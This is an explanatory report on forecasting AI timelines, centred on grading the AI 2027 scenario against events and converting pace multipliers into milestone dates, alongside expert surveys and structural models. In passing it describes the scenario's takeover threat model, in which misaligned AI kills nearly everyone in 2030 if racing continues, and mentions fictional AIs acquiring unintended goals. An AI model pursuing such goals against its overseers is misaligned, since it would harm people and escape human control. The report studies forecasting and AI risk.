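# Forecasting AI timelines by several methods: scenario grading, structural models and expert surveys

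## What an AI timeline forecast is and the three routes to one

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a defined level of ability, such as doing all of an AI company's programming or outperforming human workers at every task. Researchers have asked AI experts for such dates since at least 2009, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Other forecasters build quantitative models of what drives AI progress, or write scenarios that give dates for future events, then check them against what happens.

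A forecast is a probability distribution that gives the chance of the milestone arriving in each year, since nobody can defend a single date. Most public confusion about AI timelines comes from summarizing this distribution as one number without saying which statistic it is.

### Mode, median and mean

Suppose that a forecaster at the start of 2026 holds the following invented beliefs about some milestone.

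| Period of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030–2034 | 24% | 75% |
| 2035–2044 | 15% | 90% |
| 2045–2064 | 10% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls late in 2029. The mean, the average of all the dates weighted by their probabilities, falls in the second half of 2033 if each period counts at its midpoint. The same forecast therefore gives three dates spread over about six years. The mean is also sensitive to the latest dates. Moving the last 10% of the probability from 2045–2064 to 2065–2104 makes the mean three years later but leaves the mode and the median unchanged. If there is any chance that the milestone never arrives, the mean has no finite value. The median with a few percentiles around it is a safer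 summary.

The long right tail is typical because the milestone cannot arrive before today but can arrive many decades later than expected. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, adds that computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

### The milestones

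Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use the first three terms below, and the last two come from surveys of AI researchers.

- An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI such that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI such that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.
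- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. When the group writes "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, in its charts, it means this.
- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as Grace and colleagues define it, exists once machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost.
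- Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

The list runs roughly from easier to harder. An AC writes the code but may still need people to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill AI researchers call research taste. A SAR also has that skill. TED-AI extends the requirement from AI research to the mental work of every other profession. HLMI also covers physical work, such as surgery or wiring a house, and adds a condition on cost.

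The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed expected full automation of labor (FAOL) to arrive decades after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). These forecasts seem inconsistent because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or very soon after.

Sources also use the same label for different things. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a public forecasting survey, defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This definition omits physical work and the cost condition, so it is close to TED-AI. The median HLMI dates from the two surveys therefore refer to different events.

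### Four measures of progress

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known series, which covers software tasks. A 99% horizon would be more useful to anyone hoping to replace staff, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), reports that the 50% horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that. He cautions that the tasks are cleanly specified and that coding is only one part of AI research. He adds that the people who set the human times were new to each codebase, while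 an engineer who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time. He also passes on a METR rule of thumb that a model at its 50% horizon always succeeds on about a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third, and sometimes succeeds on the rest, which is the only group where extra attempts help.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. At an uplift of 2, engineers finish in one hour what would otherwise take two. At 1, AI makes no difference, so forecasters often track (uplift − 1). Uplift is closer than the time horizon to what forecasters want to know, but it is much harder to measure. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considers this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The update also cites an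 April 2026 internal survey at the AI company Anthropic, in which the average was 4. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that collects data on AI, had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed to do the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate exceeded 24 hours for 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built other things.

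Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a company triples its training computation and finds methods that need only a third as much computation for the same result, its effective compute grows ninefold. Measuring this adjustment requires a scale of ability, because one has to judge whether two training runs reached the same result.

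The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is such a scale. Epoch AI builds it by blending results from about 40 benchmarks, meaning standard tests for AI systems, into a single number. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* the forecasters tie it to effective compute, *E*, by a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ECI = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(*E*)

Every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, *b*. The values of *a* and *b* are chosen so that the line matches the frontier at the time of writing, which was 161 points and rising by 15 a year. *b* would be 15 if effective compute were growing tenfold a year, and 7.5 if it were growing a hundredfold.

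### *AI 2027* and its forerunner

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote a history of 2023 that followed from it, and continued year by year to 2026. He correctly predicted chatbots, export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, though not always in the right year. He had promised to continue into 2027 and beyond, but OpenAI hired him, and he didn't write the sequel until after he left in 2024.

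That sequel is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published on 3 April 2025. According to *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland wrote a first draft early in 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of that year, Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and received comments from more than 100 people.

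The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025 it and its rivals sell AI agents that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable at ordinary errands. By early 2026 OpenBrain's model Agent-1 does enough coding that the company improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace, and a month later Chinese spies steal it.

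In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain develops the superhuman coder, a milestone similar to AC but somewhat stronger, in March 2027. It runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast, because experiments still need scarce computing power and extra coders add less and less. Algorithms account for about half of all AI progress and larger computers for the other half, so overall progress roughly doubles. This report therefore distinguishes coding uplift from AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress as a whole.

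The scenario then covers the takeoff, the period from the automation of AI research to superintelligence. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives in August 2027, and an AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task follows in December. The story has two endings. AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 if OpenBrain keeps racing, but humans keep control, with a good deal of luck, if it slows down for a few months.

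Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but they never held that everything in *AI 2027* would probably happen that year. Their median forecasts for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, which they mentioned in a footnote and later moved to the foreword. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that the team kept the dates partly because changing them would have been annoying. He suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly. The story's details are even less likely. Lifland told AXRP that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals its fictional AIs end up with, and chose them anyway because a vague story gives readers nothing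 to dispute.

Despite the footnote, when the group released a new model at the end of 2025, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared its output, or Kokotajlo's new median, with the old mode. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects this at length. It puts Kokotajlo's median for AGI at 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. The delay looks like three and a half years if counted from the 2027 mode. The paper also distinguishes the median of a model's many simulated dates from the date the model gives when every parameter is set to its own median. These can differer considerably, and people other than journalists also confuse them.

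### What goes into each route and what comes out

Scenario grading compares a story like *AI 2027* with what has happened since it was written. The grader picks out the checkable predictions, decides whether events are following the same general course, and estimates a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 0.75 means progress is three quarters as fast as in the scenario, and recent gradings by the scenario's authors are around that level. Dividing the story's remaining time to each later milestone by the multiplier gives a new date for that milestone. This is a single date, so the uncertainty around it has to be estimated another way. The multiplier also means little if events stop following the story's general course.

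A structural model uses projections of computing power and research staff, and assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own development. It also needs an anchor, a measured quantity such as time horizon or coding uplift, which the modellers extrapolate to decide how capable an AI must be to reach the milestone. They run the model many times with different values for the uncertain parameters. Each run produces a date, and together the dates form a full distribution. The group's own AI Futures Model works this way. Its causes are explicit, so a critic can change one and see how the date changes, but the values of several parameters are its builders' guesses.

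A survey needs a definition, a question and a group of people to ask. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Each respondent to a question about dates gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves into one distribution. The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys a standing panel every month, made up of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth round, held in April and May 2026. A survey can draw on far more people than any modelling team, but the distribution does not show the reasons for their answers. Grace and colleagues add that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting.

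### As fast as feasible, or as fast as people allow

Two forecasters who agree about the technology can still give different dates if one assumes that development runs at full speed and the other allows for a treaty, a moratorium or a voluntary pause. For years the AI Futures Project did not say which it assumed. Its supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* specifies that the group's forecasts from then on are conditional on progress as fast as is technically feasible.

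This also changes what "all-things-considered" means. In January 2026 the group used the phrase for its forecasts of what will happen in the world, after adjusting a model's output for whatever the model leaves out. Its forecasters still make such adjustments. Brendan Halstead, for example, lowered the model's 70% probability of AC by January 2030 to 60% because he thought it was too confident. But the adjusted figure now accounts only for the model's mistakes, not for possible government intervention.

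The survey by Grace and colleagues falls in between, because its respondents had to assume, for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A war would violate that assumption, but a carefully negotiated pause might not. The instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" excludes a separate question, whether businesses would use the machines once someone could build them.

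A feasible-speed forecast leaves out the chance of a slowdown, so a reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to add it. Suppose the forecast gives a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2029, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown strong enough to push it past that date. If the slowdown is equally likely whether the technology moves quickly or slowly, the chance falls to 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because governments have more reason to act when AI is advancing fast, and those are the cases in which the milestone would have come early.

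## Grading a scenario: measuring how fast reality moves against it

*AI 2027* attaches numbers and dates to events from mid-2025 onward, so by the start of 2026 its authors had about nine months of predictions to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which the AI Futures Project published in February 2026, applies the method outlined above. Nearly all the work and judgement calls go into deciding whether events are following the scenario, and how fast.

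### From a story to a list of scores

In practice a grader has to do six things.

1. Extract the checkable predictions. A company worth $500 billion in June 2025 is checkable. "They struggle to get widespread usage" needs a judgement.
2. Fix the baseline, meaning the value of each indicator on the day the scenario starts and the path the scenario gives it from there. For *AI 2027* the starting day is 3 April 2025.
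3. Choose a cutoff date and find the outcomes.
4. Compute a pace multiplier for each prediction.
5. Group related predictions, so that many forecasts about data centres don't outvote one forecast about what AI can do.
6. Combine the groups into one number.

Finding the outcomes often requires judgment. The AI Futures Project set its cutoff at the end of 2025, which excluded Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, two strong coding models from early 2026. It said that including them would probably have made little difference.

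Test scores also depend on the software wrapped around the model. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source projects, and *AI 2027* starts from a score of 72%. The authors graded against the best result they could find for the period, 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. A comment quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, instead cites about 67% for the slightly older Claude Opus 4 running with a minimal agent. That score is below the scenario's starting point, so a grader who used it couldn't compute a sensible pace.

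The recorded value of an outcome can change even after the outcome is settled. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* first gave the best 2025 score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%.

### The pace multiplier

The formula compares two lengths of time:

pace multiplier = (time the scenario took to reach the observed value) ÷ (time reality took to reach it)

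OpenAI's valuation shows how the calculation works. It was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025. In the scenario it reaches $500 billion in June 2025, but it actually did so in October. The middle of June is 73 days after publication and the middle of October is 195 days after, so the multiplier is 73 ÷ 195 = 0.37.

Neither date is exact, though. If "June" means the end of June, the multiplier becomes 88 ÷ 195 = 0.45, close to the 44% that Lifland has given as the group's score for valuation. Depending on where in their months the two dates fall, the multiplier can be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.49. A few weeks of vagueness in a date changes the score a lot this soon after the start, but would hardly matter after three years.

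Revenue needs one more step because reality was ahead. The story has the leading company earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) had reached about $20 billion. To compute a pace, one has to find when the story gets to $20 billion. It gives $55 billion for 2026. If that means the end of 2026, and revenue grows by a constant percentage each month, the story reaches $20 billion after another

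12 × ln(20/18) ÷ ln(55/18) ≈ 1.1 months.

The same progress therefore took about nine months in reality and just over ten in the scenario, a multiplier of roughly 1.13. The authors' scores imply almost the same number. They averaged valuation and revenue into one category score of 80%, so if valuation was at 44%, revenue must have been at about 116%.

This calculation, like most of its kind, assumes a shape for the curve between two of the scenario's dates. On a straight line, a SWE-bench score of 74.5% is only a fifth of the way from the scenario's starting point of 72% to its forecast of 85% by mid-2025. If the deadline is the end of June, the scenario reaches that score in about 17 days. Opus 4.1 reached it in early August, four months in, so the multiplier is about 0.14. *AI 2027* also forecast that agents would rise from 38% to 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. According to the same LessWrong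 comment, they reached 60% on 4 August, which gives a multiplier of nearly 0.6. The two forecasts, both from the scenario's footnotes and for the same date, give multipliers that differ by a factor of four.

### The February 2026 results

The overall result was that quantitative progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The individual indicators were far apart.

| Indicator | In *AI 2027* | In reality | Pace |
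|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| 80% time horizon (METR) | Two different curves, one drawn in error | Continued fast growth | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Leading company's revenue | $18 billion at end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| AI software R&D uplift | 1.9 by end of 2026 | Late-2025 estimate close to the story's starting value | 0.17 |
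| Computing power | Several forecasts | Mostly on schedule | Near 1, with one doubtful case |

The size of the largest training run is the uncertain case. The authors' best guess was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, before the scenario began. They were not confident in this guess, because companies rarely disclose how much computation they use.

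SWE-bench surprised other people too. Respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey expected 88% by the end of the year, against an actual 81%.

### How much weight each prediction gets

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The AI Futures Project first combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the averages it used. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

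The gap exists because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, where reality was mostly on schedule. Suppose, for illustration, that those seven predictions each score 0.9 and the other eight each score 0.6. The mean over predictions is then 0.74. If computing power is one of five categories, the mean over categories is 0.66.

The authors prefer categories because they consider compute less central than the rest. Their main uncertainty about timelines is how capable an AI a given amount of compute will produce, and they can track capability directly. That seems right to me as forecasting, or at least hard to argue with.

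The method also lowered the authors' own grade, so there is little reason to suspect they picked it to flatter themselves. But a reader who thinks compute drives everything else could defend 75% or 84% from the same data.

### When the baseline moves

The lowest score in the table is for AI software R&D uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's work on better algorithms. Nobody can observe this uplift directly, so the authors estimate it. After they wrote *AI 2027*, METR published a randomized trial of early-2025 coding tools, in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The trial led the authors to decide that their starting value had been too high. They then got the score by finding where their new, lower estimate of present uplift fell on the scenario's original path.

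In an invented example, uplift in the scenario starts at 1.20 and rises by 0.02 a month, while actual uplift starts at 1.05 and rises at the same rate.

| Months since start | Uplift in the story | Uplift in reality | Month in which the story had reality's value | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 18 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 10.5 | 0.58 |
| 36 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 28.5 | 0.79 |

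In this example, reality advances at the same rate as the scenario but is always seven and a half months late. The multiplier starts at 0.17 and climbs for years, even though nothing has sped up. Anyone who used the first figure to rescale the remaining dates would badly overestimate the delay. After nine months, uplift is at 89% of its predicted level, so moving at 17% of the predicted pace does not mean having 17% of the predicted uplift.

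Measuring from the corrected start gives a multiplier of 1, but the grade then leaves out the delay of seven and a half months. Reporting the delay and the speed separately would be clearer. The authors kept the original baseline and conceded that this "arguably" graded the scenario too harshly. The choice affects the headline figure. If there were five equally weighted categories, changing uplift from 0.17 to 1 would raise their mean by about 17 percentage points.

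METR's time horizon has a different baseline problem, because the authors' published graph of its expected path contained an error in the curve. Against that curve, which readers saw in 2025, the 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the expected pace. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace implied by the authors' April 2025 model, based on a central trajectory chosen from the runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Both figures use the same METR measurements, which the authors adjusted for an updated set of tasks.

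The gap between the curves grows over time. The April 2025 trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026, while a trajectory the authors built by hand in their newer model to match the scenario's speed reaches about a year. A reader asked which of these was the prediction, but *AI 2027* doesn't have a single trajectory to grade against.

Some indicators also stop being informative. A benchmark score can't rise past 100%, and faulty questions usually put the practical ceiling lower. In another comment on the grading, generated with ChatGPT, a reader pointed out that OpenAI no longer considered SWE-bench Verified a good test of frontier models, partly because models had seen solutions in training. A slow rise near the ceiling may therefore reflect the test's limits more than the pace of AI progress. Time horizons have no ceiling, but the authors expect them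 to become harder to measure as AI improves. Newer and harder benchmarks don't help with grading this scenario, because it predates them and contains no forecasts for them.

### Grading the prose

Much of *AI 2027* has no numbers. The authors assessed these passages one at a time and judged most to be on pace.

They gave good marks to the description of mid-2025, in which companies advertise agents as personal assistants but few people use them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and it struggled to find users. The scenario's specialized coding agents also had a real counterpart in Claude Code, which was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year by September. The authors thought real coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than the fictional ones, and that people used them through workplace chat programs less than the scenario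 had described.

Other passages were less accurate. The fictional OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, while the authors put the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. AI was helping a good deal with coding but less with the rest of AI research. The authors had also forecast that no incident would be as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but they flagged a possible counterexample from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The forecast excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke, and this episode was only partly provoked.

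They admitted that one passage, on how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true at publication. Correct statements of that kind give no evidence of how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario.

Readers questioned several of the grades. One asked how the authors could score a prediction about the leader's margin without naming the leader. The same reader noted that companies in the story retrain models "frequently", with no interval given, and had taken this to mean daily or weekly updates. The authors replied that such continual learning arrives in early 2027 in the story, so it shouldn't count against the 2025 predictions. The reader also noted that OpenBrain seemed to keep its best model private for months, while real customers were getting new coding models within about a month. The authors agreed and said they had forgotten to mention it.

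The authors graded the prediction about biological weapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their biological risk levels. A reader raised a more technical objection, that Anthropic had only said it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards, and that the studies behind these decisions mostly tested help for novices. A model's ability to help a novice with a few steps is weak evidence that it could help a terrorist finish a weapon.

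Another reader noticed a tension between the two halves of the grading. On the group's April 2025 graph, Agent-1 has an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work. No real system seemed close to that, yet the authors graded passages about Agent-1 as mostly correct, probably because the wording also fits much weaker systems. "Good at many things but great at helping with AI research" covers a wide range of ability, so a favourable grade for it is weak evidence of how fast AI is progressing.

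Claims about alignment, meaning whether an AI has the goals its developers intended, are even harder to grade. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong. The pace multiplier leaves these passages out, though they matter a great deal to how the story ends.

### The August 2026 regrade

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put reality at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure.

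Some of the rise reflects events. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) had already reported that AI coding agents were improving faster than the group expected. Claude Code's annualized revenue passed $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release. Lifland also thought that valuations had caught up with the scenario, in which the leading company is worth $1 trillion in April 2026. He based this on secondary markets, where investors trade existing shares in private companies. A reader who trusted only announced funding rounds put OpenAI at $852 billion.

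The list of predictions also changed. The authors dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts and the late-2025 compute forecasts because they were old. They left out the computing budget of DeepCent, the story's leading Chinese company, for lack of data. They also estimated uplift separately for public and internal models, whereas before they had graded one estimate against both of the story's figures. Dropping SWE-bench would tend to raise the average, and dropping compute forecasts that were on schedule would tend to lower it, so the net effect is unclear. Grading the old list again alongside the new one would have shown how much of the rise was real.

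Each headline figure is an average since April 2025, so if the two are comparable, the recent pace was faster than either. At 65%, reality had covered 5.8 months of the scenario by the end of 2025, and at 75%, it had covered 12.3 months by mid-August 2026. That is 6.5 months of the scenario in 7.5 months of real time, a pace of about 87%. Part of this increase could still come from the effect in the uplift example, where a fixed delay shrinks as a share of the time elapsed.

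The authors' largest quantitative miss was public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They believe AI did become much more salient over the year and wonder whether they picked the wrong measure. They may have, but if they could change the measure after seeing the result, the forecast could never fail.

The authors thought the story's early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had held up very well, but the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", had not. In that chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power. The authors, who say they aren't China experts, had seen no sign of this. The chapter's numbers held up better. It puts Chinese models about six months behind, while a comparison using the Epoch Capabilities Index showed a gap of about four months, which the authors suspect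 is too small. They still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security OpenBrain has at that point in the story, since neither was yet secure against current AI agents.

### Graders with no stake in the scenario

The authors wrote the predictions, chose the baselines, estimated the uplift and assigned the grades. They have been fairly hard on themselves, but they know what they meant by each sentence and could easily interpret a vague one in light of what happened.

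Someone who works on AI adoption in Hamburg runs an independent online tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. AI agents gather the evidence, and the tracker's owner approves every change of status. In April 2026 the tracker listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable.

The first three groups make up 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. The tracker's owner considers this broadly in line with the authors' 65%, but the 51% is a share of predictions and the 65% is a speed. Every prediction in a scenario could come true a year late, or half of them could come true on time. The share also depends heavily on which predictions are counted. Excluding the untestable ones raises it to 27 of 44, or 61%, and also excluding the emerging ones raises it to 27 of 31, or 87%.

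The tracker is more useful for showing that most of the capability forecasts were running late, while several about security and government were early. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own, an ability that the tracker's owner matches to Agent-2 in early 2027. A single pace multiplier can't represent progress that is a year early in some areas and late in others. The tracker also isn't a fully separate check, since its owner uses the AI Futures Project's grades as one of the reference points.

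*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades another dated forecast, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. Graders of *AI 2027* could adopt this safeguard, which would have helped them grade the public salience forecast.

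The sharpest dispute about the February grades was over how to weight them. A blogger argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, since the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, and that the 65% mostly reflected less relevant measures such as benchmarks and data centres. The blogger also read the 17% as a share of the predicted uplift at first, but corrected the post after Kokotajlo and Lifland explained the revised baseline. Kokotajlo added that revenue is closely tied to what AI can do in the real world and had moved further ahead of the scenario since February. The blogger replied that revenue was enormous for such a young technology but still small compared with what one would expect from the benchmark scores.

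The blogger's point about weights still holds after the correction. If the later chapters depend on uplift, uplift should count for more than an equal share of the grade, but it is also the indicator that the authors can measure least well. It also proved unstable. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that AI-attributable acceleration, a closely related quantity, was five months ahead of the scenario.

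Another commenter objected that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one of steady progress until early 2027 and one of sudden transformation afterwards, and that success in predicting the first is weak evidence for the second. The blogger had similarly written that people who expect explosive progress would make much the same predictions as those who expect something slower until very advanced AI arrives. Lifland disagreed. He expected useful evidence to appear earlier, though he thought it would need careful interpretation and many people might miss it. The gradings so far cover only the part of the scenario on which both groups largely agree.

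## Turning a measured pace into a date

If reality runs at 0.75 of the speed of *AI 2027*, each month of the story takes a month and ten days. Assuming that this continues, a forecaster can redate any later event in the story by stretching the time between the story's start and that event:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) ÷ pace

The start date stays fixed because the scenario and reality were at the same point on the day of publication. The AI Futures Project puts the start at 2025.25, the beginning of April 2025, and the scenario's Automated Coder (AC) at 2027.0, the beginning of January 2027, which is 21 months later. Dividing 21 months by a pace of 0.75 gives 28 months, so AC arrives around the start of August 2027. A pace of 0.65 gives 32.3 months, or December 2027, and a pace of 0.60 gives 35 months, or March 2028.

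These results agree with the dates the group published in August 2026, which were mid-2027 for a pace of 75% and early 2028 for 60%. Because the pace is in the formula's denominator, lowering it shifts the date more than raising it by the same amount. Raising the pace from 75% to 90% brings AC forward by less than five months, while lowering it to 60% delays AC by seven.

### Choosing the scenario's own date

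The story's side panel doesn't mention AC, but it dates the superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, to March 2027. Placing AC two months before that is reasonable, but the authors don't explain the choice. With a pace of 0.65, dating AC to mid-March 2027 instead of the beginning of January moves the result from December 2027 to April 2028.

The February 2026 grading seems to have used January too. It described the story's takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, as happening "over the course of 2027", and at a 65% pace it moved this window to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The formula moves January 2027 to December 2027 and the end of December 2027 to late June 2029, which matches both ends of that window.

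Kokotajlo wrote in the spring that a pace of roughly 65% would bring AC "in 2028". The small difference from December 2027 may be rounding, or it could come from using the March milestone or from a correction for slower growth that the February grading applied.

The next table applies the formula to four milestones, counting each month named in the story from its middle, except for AC.

| Milestone | In *AI 2027* | Pace 0.60 | Pace 0.65 | Pace 0.75 | Pace 0.90 |
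|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Start of January 2027 | March 2028 | December 2027 | August 2027 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | July 2028 | April 2028 | November 2027 | June 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | March 2029 | November 2028 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | October 2029 | May 2029 | November 2028 | April 2028 |

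The choice of pace matters more for later milestones. Changing the pace from 0.60 to 0.90 shifts the date for AC by a year and the date for superintelligence by a year and a half.

### The correction for slower growth

Stretching a scenario's calendar to fit a slower pace assumes that investment will grow as fast in the later years as in the original ones. *AI 2027* sets its takeoff in 2027, while companies are still rapidly adding computing power and research staff. By 2028 or 2029 that growth may have slowed, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending at the same rate.

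Simple rescaling had given a takeoff running from late 2027 to mid-2029. In February the AI Futures Project corrected these dates for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and labour, using the quantitative model of AI progress it had described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The forecasters first switched off the slowdown in the model and set the parameters to reproduce the rescaled dates. They then switched the slowdown back on, and the takeoff shifted to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

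The correction delayed the start of the takeoff by about half a year and the end by about a year, which lengthened the takeoff from roughly eighteen months to two years. The end moved more because more years of slower growth come before it. The model leaves out any speedup from AI that designs better chips, which would shorten the takeoff.

The uncorrected window depends only on the scenario and its grades, but the corrected one also depends on the model's assumptions about how much computing power and research labour matter. If those assumptions are wrong, the corrected window and the model's own forecast will be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is weak support for either.

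The August update went back to the uncorrected formula, which one of its footnotes gives in full. Under that formula, raising the pace from 0.65 to 0.75 moves the date for coding automation four months earlier, from December 2027 to August 2027. The published dates, "mid-2028" in February and "mid-2027" in August, are a year apart, but they come from different formulas.

### If the pace isn't constant

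Dividing the whole distance to AC by the average pace so far assumes that the rest of the scenario will unfold at that pace.

The two gradings suggest that they might not, since together they imply a recent pace of about 0.87. Treating the first grade as a February figure, so that it covers ten months and the second covers sixteen, gives an even higher number:

(0.75 × 16 − 0.65 × 10) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.92

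Neither figure is a measurement, because the list of indicators changed between the gradings, but both are useful for finding out how much the assumption matters. To use a recent pace, the forecaster starts from the present and stretches only the part of the story that remains:

new date = today + (scenario months remaining) ÷ recent pace

By mid-August 2026, real events had covered 12.3 months of the scenario, leaving 8.7 months before AC. At the average pace of 0.75, the rest would take 11.6 months, putting AC at the start of August 2027, as before. At 0.87, it would take ten months, and AC would arrive in mid-June. Even a pace of 1 from mid-August 2026 on would bring AC forward only to early May.

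The choice between average and recent pace moves the AC date by less than three months, about as much as the choice between January and March in the story. It matters more for superintelligence, since at a pace of 0.87 the rest of the story ends in July rather than November 2028.

Real progress was about three months behind the scenario at the end of 2025 and about four months behind in August 2026. If the delay stays at four months, AC arrives in May 2027. Under the formula, the delay grows in proportion to elapsed time and reaches seven months by the time AC arrives. Less than a year and a half of data is too little to tell which is right.

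### Stretching a takeoff

The same assumption is much harder to defend for the takeoff, because progress in the scenario speeds up there. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how much faster AI software would improve with AI's help than with human researchers alone. Their multipliers were 5 with a superhuman coder, 25 with a superhuman AI researcher, 250 with an AI vastly better than the best human researchers, and 2,000 with superintelligence.

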